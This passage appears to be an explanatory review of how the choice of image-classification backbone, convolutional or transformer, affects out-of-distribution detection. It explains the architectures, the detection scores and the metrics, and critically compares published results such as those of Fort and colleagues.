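# How the choice of vision backbone affects out-of-distribution detection and robustness in image classification

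## What are these backbones, and how is detection of unfamiliar images measured?

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Researchers usually use ImageNet-1k, a dataset with 1,000 classes, many of them animal species and household objects, and about 1.28 million training photographs. A classifier trained on it can assign only those classes, so it mislabels photographs of anything else, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying such photographs. It uses a score computed from the classifier that should be high for images of the trained classes (in-distribution, or ID, images) and low for everything else. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains none of the trained classes, even in the background. After rejecting an image, a system might ask a person for help,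 move to a safe state or give no answer.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also introduced the simplest detector still in use.

A modern image classifier consists mostly of its backbone, the network that turns an image into a list of numbers for a final layer to classify. Until about 2020, nearly all strong backbones were convolutional networks. Researchers then began using transformers, which were first built for text. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reported that large pretrained transformers were much better than earlier models at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones that resemble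 them. Researchers have since argued about how much of this improvement comes from the architecture.

### From image to score

Write $\phi(x)$ for the output of the backbone on image $x$. It is a vector of $d$ numbers, the features, and $d$ depends on the model: 2,048 for ResNet-50, 768 for the base-size Vision Transformer. The final linear layer multiplies the features by a matrix $W$ with one row per class and adds a constant per class:

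$$z = W\phi(x) + b.$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits. Logit $z_k$ is large when the features line up with row $k$ of the matrix. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$.

A post-hoc detector leaves this trained network unchanged and computes one score per image from the probabilities, the logits, the features or some combination. Müller and Hein (2025) explain in *Mahalanobis++* that this is practical because the best networks have usually been pretrained on very large datasets, some of them private, so a user who wants better detection can rarely retrain the network.

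Each step from features to probabilities can discard information. ResNet-50 maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Softmax discards a little more information, as an example below shows.

### ResNet, BiT and DenseNet

*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) compares vision architectures by how their layers mix information. Each layer mixes information across the features at one position of the image, across positions, or both at once. The architectures differ mainly in how they mix information across positions.

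A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, over the image and computes a weighted sum with the same weights at every position. Its output is a stack of feature maps, or channels, each holding the response to one learned pattern at every position. A 3×3 convolution mixes each position with its immediate neighbours, so distant parts of the image can influence each other only after many layers. A 1×1 convolution mixes only the channels at a single position.

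The ResNet came out of a puzzle about depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer convolutional network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its training error was higher too, so overfitting could not be the explanation. Their remedy was to let each block compute a correction to its input $x$ and add the input back:

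$$y = \mathcal{F}(x) + x.$$

With these skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%. In ResNet-50, $\mathcal{F}$ consists of three convolutions: a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution that mixes neighbouring positions, and another 1×1 convolution that restores the original number of channels. Batch normalisation follows each one and rescales every channel using its mean and variance over the current batch of training images. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After 16 such blocks, the image has shrunk to a 7×7 grid, and the network averages each of its 2,048 channels over that grid to get the features. Because a ReLU comes just before the averaging, ResNet-50 features are never negative, a property that some detectors depend on.

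Big Transfer, or BiT, is a family of ResNets built for pretraining on one large dataset and fine-tuning on another. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) started from ResNet-v2, which normalises before each convolution instead of after it. They replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within a single image, and added weight standardisation, which rescales the convolution weights. One reason was that batch normalisation keeps running statistics of the data, which cause problems when the data change.

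The letter in BiT-S, BiT-M and BiT-L refers to the pretraining data, not the size of the network. BiT-S is pretrained on ImageNet-1k, BiT-M on ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, and BiT-L on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images with noisy labels. A suffix gives the size of the network. R50x1 is a 50-layer ResNet of ordinary width, and R101x3 has 101 layers, each three times as wide.

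DenseNet treats the skip connection differently. In a ResNet, addition blends a block's output with its input. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, concatenate instead, so that layer $\ell$ receives the feature maps of all earlier layers side by side:

$$x_\ell = H_\ell([x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}]).$$

Here $H_\ell$ stands for batch normalisation, ReLU and convolution. The number of new maps each layer adds, called the growth rate, is small. DenseNet-121 enters its first dense block with 64 maps, and each of the block's six layers adds 32, for a total of 256. A transition layer then halves the number of maps with a 1×1 convolution and halves the resolution by averaging. Four such blocks lead to 1,024 features. Earlier maps pass through a block unchanged, so its last layer can use the first layer's output directly.

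### ViT and Swin

The Vision Transformer, or ViT, drops convolution almost entirely. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. A linear map turns the 768 pixel values of each patch into a vector, called a token. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, since the tokens otherwise carry no information about where their patches came from, and puts a "class token" at the front of the sequence.

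Each block then applies self-attention followed by a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), two linear layers with a nonlinearity between them. For self-attention, the block computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every token by linear maps, and combines them as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av,$$

where $z$ is the table of tokens (not the logits) and $D_h$ is the length of a query. Row $i$ of $A$ holds one weight for every token in the image, large where that token's key matches the query of token $i$. The new content of token $i$ is the average of all the values under those weights. A convolution applies the same weights to every image once training is over, whereas attention computes fresh weights from each image. ViT-Base runs 12 of these operations ("heads") in parallel in each of its 12 blocks. With the skip connections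 written out, block $\ell$ computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

MSA is multi-head attention, and LN is LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers within each token. After the last block, the model applies LayerNorm to the class token again and uses the result as the feature vector. Unlike ResNet-50's features, its entries can be positive or negative.

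Attention in a ViT can link opposite corners of an image in the first block, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to much of the image while others attend mostly to nearby regions. However, almost nothing in the architecture encodes that neighbouring pixels belong together, so the network has to learn spatial relations from data. When trained on ImageNet-1k without strong regularisation, their ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. The ViTs overtook the ResNets only with larger pretraining sets. For practically every ViT that does well in the detection literature, we therefore have to ask how much the pretraining data contributed.

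Swin (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Swin Transformer*) is a transformer that restores some of the structure of convolutional networks. It splits a 224×224 image into 4×4-pixel patches, which gives a 56×56 grid of 3,136 tokens. Attention among all of them would need nearly ten million weights per head, so Swin divides the grid into windows of 7×7 tokens and computes attention only inside each window, which cuts the number of weights by a factor of 64. More generally, on a grid of $h \times w$ tokens with $C$ channels and windows of $M \times M$, the amount of computation falls from $4hwC^2 + 2(hw)^2C$ to $4hwC^2 + 2M^2hwC$, and the latter grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

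Attention within fixed windows would not connect different regions of an image, so every second block shifts the window grid by three tokens down and across. Tokens that were on opposite sides of a border then share a window. Swin also adds a learned bias $B$ to the attention scores that depends on the relative position of two tokens, $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^\top/\sqrt{d} + B)v$, where $d$ here is the length of a query. Between stages, it merges each 2×2 group of tokens into one and doubles the number of channels. The grid shrinks from 56×56 to 7×7 over the stages, as in a ResNet.

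### ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer

If Swin moved transformers toward convolution, ConvNeXt went the other way. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, took a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step to resemble a Swin transformer, without ever adding attention. The block they ended with has four parts and a skip connection around them:

1. A 7×7 depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. It mixes positions and leaves channels apart, much as attention's weighted average does, over a neighbourhood the size of a Swin window.
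2. One LayerNorm in place of a ResNet block's several batch normalisations.
3. A 1×1 convolution that widens the vector at each position fourfold, followed by GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.
4. A 1×1 convolution that brings the width back down.

Most of the steps changed accuracy little on their own. Swapping ReLU for GELU left it at 80.6%, and replacing batch normalisation with LayerNorm raised it from 81.4% to 81.5%. Removing all but one activation per block gave a larger gain, from 80.6% to 81.3%. The finished network, ConvNeXt, reached 82.0% on ImageNet-1k, against 81.3% for the Swin model that uses the same amount of computation. ConvNeXt is useful for studying detection because it is a convolutional network with a transformer's layout, normalisation and training. If ResNet and ViT differ in detection but ConvNeXt and Swin do not, attention is unlikely to be the cause of the difference.

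MLP-Mixer does without both convolution and attention. Like ViT it cuts the image into patches and turns them into a table, with one row for each of $S$ patches and one column for each of $C$ channels. Tolstikhin and colleagues then alternate two MLPs. The token-mixing MLP works down the columns, so it combines the values of one channel across all patches. The channel-mixing MLP works along the rows, so it combines all channels of one patch:

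$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LN}(X)_{*,i}\big), \qquad Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LN}(U)_{j,*}\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ is GELU. Like ViT, Mixer connects every patch with every other from the first layer, but its weights are the same for all images. It needs no position vectors, because each patch has its own place in the columns. Mixer averages over patches at the end to produce the features. It overfits easily. Trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k, the base model reached 76.4%, about 3 points below the ViT of the same size, although their training losses were nearly the same.

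### Four detection scores

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* warns against taking this number at face value, since wrong answers also have high average probabilities. But a detector can work without accurate probabilities, as long as familiar images score higher than unfamiliar ones. MSP has held up well by that standard, and the 2021 survey still calls it a baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass".

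The max logit score skips the softmax:

$$s_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_k z_k.$$

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the largest logit as a detection score in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019). They tested it on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k and on Places365, a scene dataset, and remark that its value had been hard to see in earlier, smaller experiments. A later paper, *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), interprets the largest logit as a measure of the extent to which an image contains features characteristic of the trained classes.

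The energy score uses all the logits. In its usual form, without a temperature setting, the energy is $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and detectors use its negative so that a high score again means a familiar image:

$$s_{\text{E}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

This sum behaves like a soft maximum. It is never smaller than the largest logit and, with 1,000 classes, exceeds it by at most $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$.

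A classifier with three classes is enough to show how the scores differ.

| Logits | MSP | Max logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 6 | 6.01 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 2 | 2.55 |
| (12, 7, 6) | 0.99 | 12 | 12.01 |
| (6, 6, 0) | 0.50 | 6 | 6.69 |

All the scores rate the image in the first row as more familiar than the one in the second. The largest softmax probability for (6, 1, 0) is $e^6/(e^6 + e^1 + e^0) = 403.4/407.1 \approx 0.99$, and for (2, 1, 1) it is $7.39/12.83 \approx 0.58$.

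The third row is the first with 6 added to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP stays the same, while the max logit and the negative energy both rise by 6. Any such common shift cancels in the exact relation $\log s_{\text{MSP}} = s_{\text{ML}} - s_{\text{E}}$. The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the common level of the logits. Whether that level helps detection depends on the network, since it may closely track familiarity in some networks and be mostly noise in others.

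The last row shows how MSP can fail when many classes are similar. If a photograph of a dog fits two breeds equally well, the breeds split the probability and MSP drops to 0.50, below the score of the second row, even though the dog is familiar. The max logit stays at 6. ImageNet-1k contains many such near-duplicate classes.

The fourth score ignores the logits and looks at where an image lands among the features of the training images. Müller and Hein credit it to work by Lee and colleagues in 2018. The recipe starts by running all $N$ training images through the backbone and computing the mean $\mu_c$ of the features in each class $c$. It then pools the deviations from those means into one covariance matrix for all classes:

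$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top.$$

For a new image, the score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured on the scale of that covariance:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Fort and colleagues multiply the distance by ½, which doesn't change the ranking of images. To see the effect of $\Sigma^{-1}$, suppose two independent features vary around their class means with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the mean along the first feature has a squared distance of $4/4 = 1$, which is ordinary, but an image 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of $4/0.25 = 16$ and looks unfamiliar.

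The classes share one covariance matrix partly because an estimate for a single class would be very noisy. ImageNet-1k has about 1,280 training images per class, while a covariance matrix for 1,024 features has over half a million separate entries. Sharing the matrix assumes that the features of every class form a Gaussian cloud of the same shape, and this assumption fits some backbones far better than others.

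### AUROC and FPR95

A detector accepts an image when its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and rejects it otherwise. Researchers usually report two metrics that don't require choosing $\tau$ by hand.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) defines it as the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. For example, if four ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.58, and two OOD images score 0.90 and 0.50, the ID image has the higher score in six of the eight possible pairs. The AUROC is therefore 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

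FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. The threshold can be surprisingly low. In an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, with MSP as the score, it was 0.38 for both a ViT and a ResNet-50, so an unfamiliar object with a top probability of 0.40 would be accepted.

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree sharply. A detector that ranks 94% of ID images above every OOD image and the other 6% below every OOD image has a high AUROC of 94%. But to accept 95% of ID images, the threshold has to drop below all the OOD images, so FPR95 is 100%. FPR95 depends mostly on the least typical ID images, so a backbone can look strong on one measure and mediocre on the other.

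### Unfamiliar classes and altered images

How hard detection is depends on what the OOD images show. Fort and colleagues illustrate this with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes such as flowers, fish and vehicles. If the OOD images are house numbers from the SVHN dataset, the task is far-OOD, and several methods had reached an AUROC near 99% by 2021. If they come from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include cats, deer and trucks, the task is near-OOD, and the best result before their paper was about 85%. No sharp line separates near-OOD from far-OOD. Galil and colleagues give the viceroy butterfly as an example at the near end. It is not an ImageNet-1k class but closely resembles the monarch, which is. All 525 classifiers they studied labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

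Covariate shift is a different problem, in which the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as in a sketch of a dog or a blurred photograph of a bus. The classifier should still label these images "dog" and "bus". A detector that rejects every blurred photograph would therefore discard images that the classifier might have labelled correctly. ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual places and at unusual angles, includes both familiar classes with changed appearance and classes that are new to an ImageNet-1k classifier. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet-1k, and Kolesnikov and colleagues used only those to test whether BiT still recognised them. The other 200 would be candidates for an OOD test of an ImageNet-1k classifier.

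These are the main OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k classifiers, most of them as Bitterwolf and colleagues describe them:

- iNaturalist plants: 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species.
- Places: 9,822 photographs of 50 kinds of scene.
- Textures: 5,640 images of 47 surface patterns, such as stripes.
- Species: about 700,000 photographs of 1,316 species.
- ImageNet-O: 2,000 images from ImageNet-21k to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence.
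- OpenImage-O: 17,632 varied images that human labellers judged to be OOD.
- Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB): a hard and an easy set of 1,000 classes each, based on distances in WordNet, the dictionary hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels.
- The benchmark of Galil and colleagues: eleven difficulty levels of ImageNet-21k classes, built separately for each model.
- NINCO: 5,879 images in 64 classes, each checked by hand for ImageNet-1k objects.
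- Unit tests: 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as all-black or noise.

Several of the older sets contain many images that show an ImageNet-1k object, which distorts the results. Studies of covariate shift commonly use ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs. Studies on small images mostly pair CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with one another.

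### Why comparing published models is not enough

If a downloaded ResNet and a downloaded ViT have different AUROCs, the architecture may not be the reason, because the models often differ in other ways too. The original ResNet-50 was trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on 1.28 million images. A typical ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about eleven times as many images and twenty times as many classes. Some of those extra classes may be ones that the test treats as unfamiliar.

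Pretraining data makes a large difference even to plain accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got 77.91% on ImageNet-1k from a ViT-B/16 pretrained only on that dataset and 83.97% from the same architecture pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For BiT's largest ResNet, the same change of data raised accuracy from 81.30% to 85.39%. Both gains are several times the 0.7-point gap between the final ConvNeXt and its Swin counterpart.

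The training recipe matters too. In their ConvNeXt experiments, Liu and colleagues first retrained an ordinary ResNet-50 in the style of a transformer, with 300 epochs, a different optimiser and much heavier augmentation and regularisation. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% with no change to the 2015 architecture. This increase is nearly half of the total gain from the old ResNet-50 to the finished ConvNeXt.

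Detection could be even more sensitive to such choices, because some of them directly affect confidence. The same recipe includes label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class to about 0.9 instead of 1, and mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with blended labels. Both change the probabilities that MSP depends on, whatever the backbone. So if a ViT ranks above a ResNet in a table of published models, the cause may be attention, extra data, model size, or the training recipe. Comparing the architectures themselves requires holding the other factors fixed.

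## What did the first comparison of ViT, ResNet and MLP-Mixer find?

The claim that transformers are better than convolutional networks at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images comes mainly from ten rows of results that Fort and colleagues published in 2021. They took five existing models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, fine-tuned every layer on CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10, and used the other CIFAR dataset as the source of OOD images. Using the same pretraining set for every model removes one of the largest confounds in comparisons of published networks.

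The five models were two BiT ResNets, ViT-B/16, MLP-Mixer-B/16 and R50+ViT-B/16, a hybrid in which a ResNet-50 processes the image first and the transformer works on the ResNet's feature maps instead of raw patches. The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent. The ID dataset is CIFAR-100 in the first three columns of numbers and CIFAR-10 in the last three.

| Backbone | CIFAR-100 accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis |
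|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50+ViT-B/16 | 91.71 | 92.08 | 96.23 | 98.70 | 97.75 | 98.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 | 98.10 | 97.68 | 98.42 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.40 | 90.22 | 95.31 | 97.58 | 96.28 | 97.85 |
| BiT-M R101x3 | 91.55 | 83.69 | 90.10 | 97.36 | 85.34 | 94.55 |
| BiT-M R50x1 | 87.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 | 97.47 | 85.87 | 95.52 |

With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, ViT-B/16 beats the larger BiT by 8.2 points with MSP and by 5.4 points with the Mahalanobis detector. The hybrid achieves the paper's headline figure of 96%, up from an earlier best of about 85%. The larger BiT, a pretrained ResNet, reaches 90.10%, which accounts for about five of those eleven points of improvement.

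The result here depends heavily on which ResNet is used. Replacing BiT-R50x1 with BiT-R101x3 raises the Mahalanobis AUROC by 8.4 points, more than the gap between BiT-R101x3 and ViT. But with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the smaller BiT does slightly better than the larger one on both scores.

ViT's lead also depends on the detector. In the CIFAR-10 columns, ViT leads BiT-R50x1 by 11.8 points with MSP but by only 2.9 with the Mahalanobis detector. This ResNet's features separate the two datasets fairly well, but much of that separation is lost when the network reduces the features to a single top probability.

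### How close the results are to the ceiling

To get a rough idea of human performance, Fort and colleagues did the task themselves. They viewed 20 images at a time, drawn from both datasets, and clicked on those that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They averaged an AUROC of 95.9% over three sessions, with 3,780 images in total.

The human player's result is better compared with ViT-B/16's 98.42% than with the hybrid's 96%, because the 98.42% was also measured with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The comparison is still a little unfair to the human, whose clicks are yes-or-no answers. The AUROC of such answers is just the average of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar images rejected. A detector with a graded score can also rank the doubtful cases in between.

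The labels limit what any detector can achieve. The CIFAR-10 images that the fine-tuned ViT rated most similar to CIFAR-100 included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer", as well as cars and trucks that resembled CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars. Differences of a few tenths of a point near the top of the table therefore probably don't mean much.

A detector with an AUROC of 96% can still make many mistakes. At a threshold that catches 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the hybrid's Mahalanobis detector also rejects 18.7% of the familiar CIFAR-100 images, and its MSP detector rejects 37.7%.

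On easier OOD sets, the hybrid fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached a Mahalanobis AUROC of 97.80% for SVHN house numbers, 99.03% for textures and 93.95% for Places365 scenes. Fort and colleagues gave no results for BiT or Mixer on these sets, so their evidence about architecture covers only near-OOD detection.

They also tested giving the detector some information about the unfamiliar classes. They trained a small classifier on the hybrid's features, with the OOD classes as extra outputs, and used the total probability of the ID classes as the score. One labelled image per OOD class raised the AUROC to 98.70%, and ten raised it to 99.46%. When the hybrid had not first been fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, one image per class gave only 88.73%.

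Even the names of the unfamiliar classes can help. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored 69.49% when it compared images with only the CIFAR-100 class names, and 94.68% when it also had the CIFAR-10 names. But a user seldom knows which unfamiliar classes will turn up. Fort and colleagues also did not repeat the few-image experiment with BiT or Mixer.

### Accuracy, size and attention

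Higher classification accuracy does not explain ViT's advantage, at least on CIFAR-100, where BiT-R101x3 is 0.6 points more accurate than ViT-B/16 but worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Fort and colleagues also stopped fine-tuning one ViT early, at 88.71% accuracy. It reached a Mahalanobis AUROC of 93.05%, about three points above BiT-R101x3, although the ViT was nearly three points less accurate.

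Among ViTs, the more accurate models are also better at out-of-distribution detection. In the final version of their paper, Fort and colleagues added the larger ViT-L/16, which had an accuracy of 94.73% and a Mahalanobis AUROC of 97.98%. An ensemble of ViTs reached an AUROC of 98.11%. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) also reports a positive correlation between accuracy and detection on ImageNet, across architectures including ViT and MLP-Mixer. Because this correlation is a trend over many models, two architectures with the same accuracy can still differ in detection.

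ViT's advantage does not come from being larger. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) lists 388 million parameters for BiT-R101x3, more than four times as many as ViT-B/16 has.

That leaves the architecture, and Fort and colleagues suggest that the difference between a ResNet and a transformer may be the reason. But MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, comes within 0.2 points of ViT with the Mahalanobis detector and within 1.7 points with MSP, well ahead of both BiT models. So on this task, a network without attention can detect out-of-distribution images about as well as ViT, though Mixer does much worse in later tests on ImageNet. Convolution doesn't seem to be harmful in itself either, since the hybrid, which has a ResNet at its front, has the best results in the table.

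ViT and Mixer also both use patches, long-range connections from the first layer, LayerNorm and GELU, all of which BiT lacks. Training could matter too. Paul and Chen point out that ViT was trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser, and BiT with neither. With only five models, we can't tell which of these differences causes the gap.

### What the pretraining contributes

Fort and colleagues read the Mixer result as evidence that pretraining helps ViT and Mixer more than it helps BiT. This is a claim about two differences. If $A$ is the AUROC, it says that

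$$A^{\text{ViT}}_{\text{pretrained}} - A^{\text{ViT}}_{\text{scratch}} \;>\; A^{\text{BiT}}_{\text{pretrained}} - A^{\text{BiT}}_{\text{scratch}},$$

and likewise for Mixer. The table contains only the pretrained terms. If ViT had the same advantage over BiT without any pretraining, the table would look exactly the same. The paper's picture of the feature space doesn't settle the matter, because it sets a pretrained ViT beside a small ResNet-20 trained only on CIFAR-100, which changes the architecture and the pretraining together.

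One experiment varies the pretraining while keeping the architecture fixed. It uses a ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method that trains the network, without labels, to produce matching outputs for different views of the same image. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, this model was 88.95% accurate, so the early-stopped ViT is a fair comparison.

| ViT-B/16 pretraining | CIFAR-100 accuracy | MSP AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
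|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, without labels | 88.95 | 81.25 | 88.78 |
| Supervised, stopped early | 88.71 | 88.82 | 93.05 |
| Supervised, fully fine-tuned | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |

At nearly equal accuracy, supervised pretraining improves detection by 4.3 points with the Mahalanobis detector and 7.6 with MSP. Fort and colleagues stress that the DINO-pretrained transformer still beats the earlier best of 85%. But it scores below BiT-R101x3, a ResNet, with both detectors, which is at least as informative because it shows that the transformer architecture alone doesn't guarantee good detection.

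However, the experiment may not isolate the effect of labels. Fort and colleagues describe the DINO model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that few self-supervised models pretrained on datasets of that size were publicly available. If the DINO model was pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, part of the gap would be due to the amount of data.

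Miyai and colleagues compared supervised and DINO pretraining on ImageNet-1k alone, using a small ViT and training only its final layer after pretraining. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the supervised model had an MSP AUROC of 75.68% and the DINO model 73.29%. When the OOD images came from 30 ImageNet classes instead, the supervised model had 89.54% and the DINO model 56.62%. Supervised pretraining seems to help most when the OOD images show classes that the network was trained to classify during pretraining.

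ImageNet-21k has labelled classes for cats, deer and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. All five models in the original comparison were trained on such images, so the overlap can't by itself explain why ViT beats BiT. But it may well have raised all the scores, and some backbones may retain more of what they learned about these classes than others after fine-tuning.

The same experiments included a supervised ResNet-50 about the same size as the small ViT. It scored 73.88% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, only 1.8 points below the ViT. The set-up differs too much from Fort and colleagues' for a direct comparison, but this small difference is a reason to doubt that a gap of 8 or 10 points is typical of the two architectures.

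The choice of models and data also limits the findings. BiT, a design from 2019, was the only convolutional family in the comparison. Each backbone had only one or two checkpoints, and nobody repeated the pretraining with a different random seed, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. The architecture comparison used only two datasets, both of 32×32-pixel images.

### Other studies from 2021

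Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *OODformer* and were more definite about the cause. Their ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, detected CIFAR-10 with a Mahalanobis AUROC of 96.1%, against 73.7% for their ResNet baseline. They attribute the advantage to attention, which they believe lets the network gather an object's attributes from across the image and detect when some are missing or wrong.

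Their study does fill one gap in the evidence, because it includes ResNets with and without ImageNet pretraining. These are some of the results with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD:

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 95.4 | 87.5 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 97.1 | 89.9 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| DeiT-Small | 97.6 | 96.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

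DeiT is a ViT trained on ImageNet alone, with stronger augmentation, so DeiT-Small and the pretrained ResNet-50 are a closer match than most pairs from that year. DeiT-Small is 6.7 points better. This is the strongest early evidence for the transformer, although the training recipes still differ. Pretraining adds only 2.4 points to the ResNet-50. Koner and colleagues report no results for a ViT without pretraining, so we still can't tell whether pretraining helps transformers more than ResNets.

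The ResNet figures also depend heavily on who trained the network. On the same task, with the Mahalanobis detector, the BiT-R50x1 of Fort and colleagues reached 95.52%, which is 5.6 points above the pretrained ResNet-50 of Koner and colleagues and also higher than their DeiT-Tiny. Koner and colleagues did not include MLP-Mixer, so their explanation was not tested against a network that does well without attention.

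Paul and Chen compared ViT with BiT on ImageNet-1k, mostly to see how well the models recognise altered images. One of their six test sets, ImageNet-O, tests OOD detection, and ViT did better there too. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), for which guessing scores about 17% with the usual 2,000 OOD and 10,000 ID images. A ResNet-50 scored 16.76%, no better than guessing, and a small ViT trained on the same data scored 22.50%. This comparison favours the ViT, because ImageNet-O consists of images that fooled a ResNet-50.

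Changing the pretraining data had a much larger effect. ViT-B/16 scored 26.25% when pretrained on ImageNet-1k and 54.61% when pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Some of this increase may reflect ImageNet-O classes that the model had already learned in pretraining. Paul and Chen attribute ViT's robustness to both attention and pretraining, and acknowledge that they didn't examine the effect of regularisation.

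*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), published later that year, criticises earlier comparisons of ResNet-50 with the much larger ViT-B. It compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-Small, which is similar in size and has almost identical ImageNet accuracy. The transformer's supposed advantage against adversarial attacks, which alter an image on purpose to cause a mistake, disappeared when the ResNet was trained with the transformer's recipe. The transformer still did better on images with a changed appearance, and the ablations suggested that this was due to its architecture. The study did not test the detection of unfamiliar classes, so it does not show whether any transformer advantage there would disappear or remain under the same training recipe.

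By 2022, the "almost unanimous conclusion" of the literature was that transformers are more robust and give better uncertainty estimates, according to Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They consider the early comparisons mostly misleading because ConvNeXt did not exist yet and researchers credited self-attention without isolating its effect.

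Fort and colleagues attributed the improvement to "large-scale pre-trained transformers" in their abstract, but to "large-scale pre-training" in the version on Google's research site. The cause was still unsettled two years later. *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection* (2023), which tested a fine-tuning method called CIDER, again found pretrained ViTs ahead of ResNets and listed the type of model, the pretraining and the number of parameters as possible reasons.

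## Do modern convolutional networks match transformers?

Fort and colleagues had no modern convolutional network to compare with ViT. Pinto and colleagues added ConvNeXt and moved the comparison to ImageNet. They downloaded 13 trained models: six BiTs, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swins. All 13 had been trained first on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1k.

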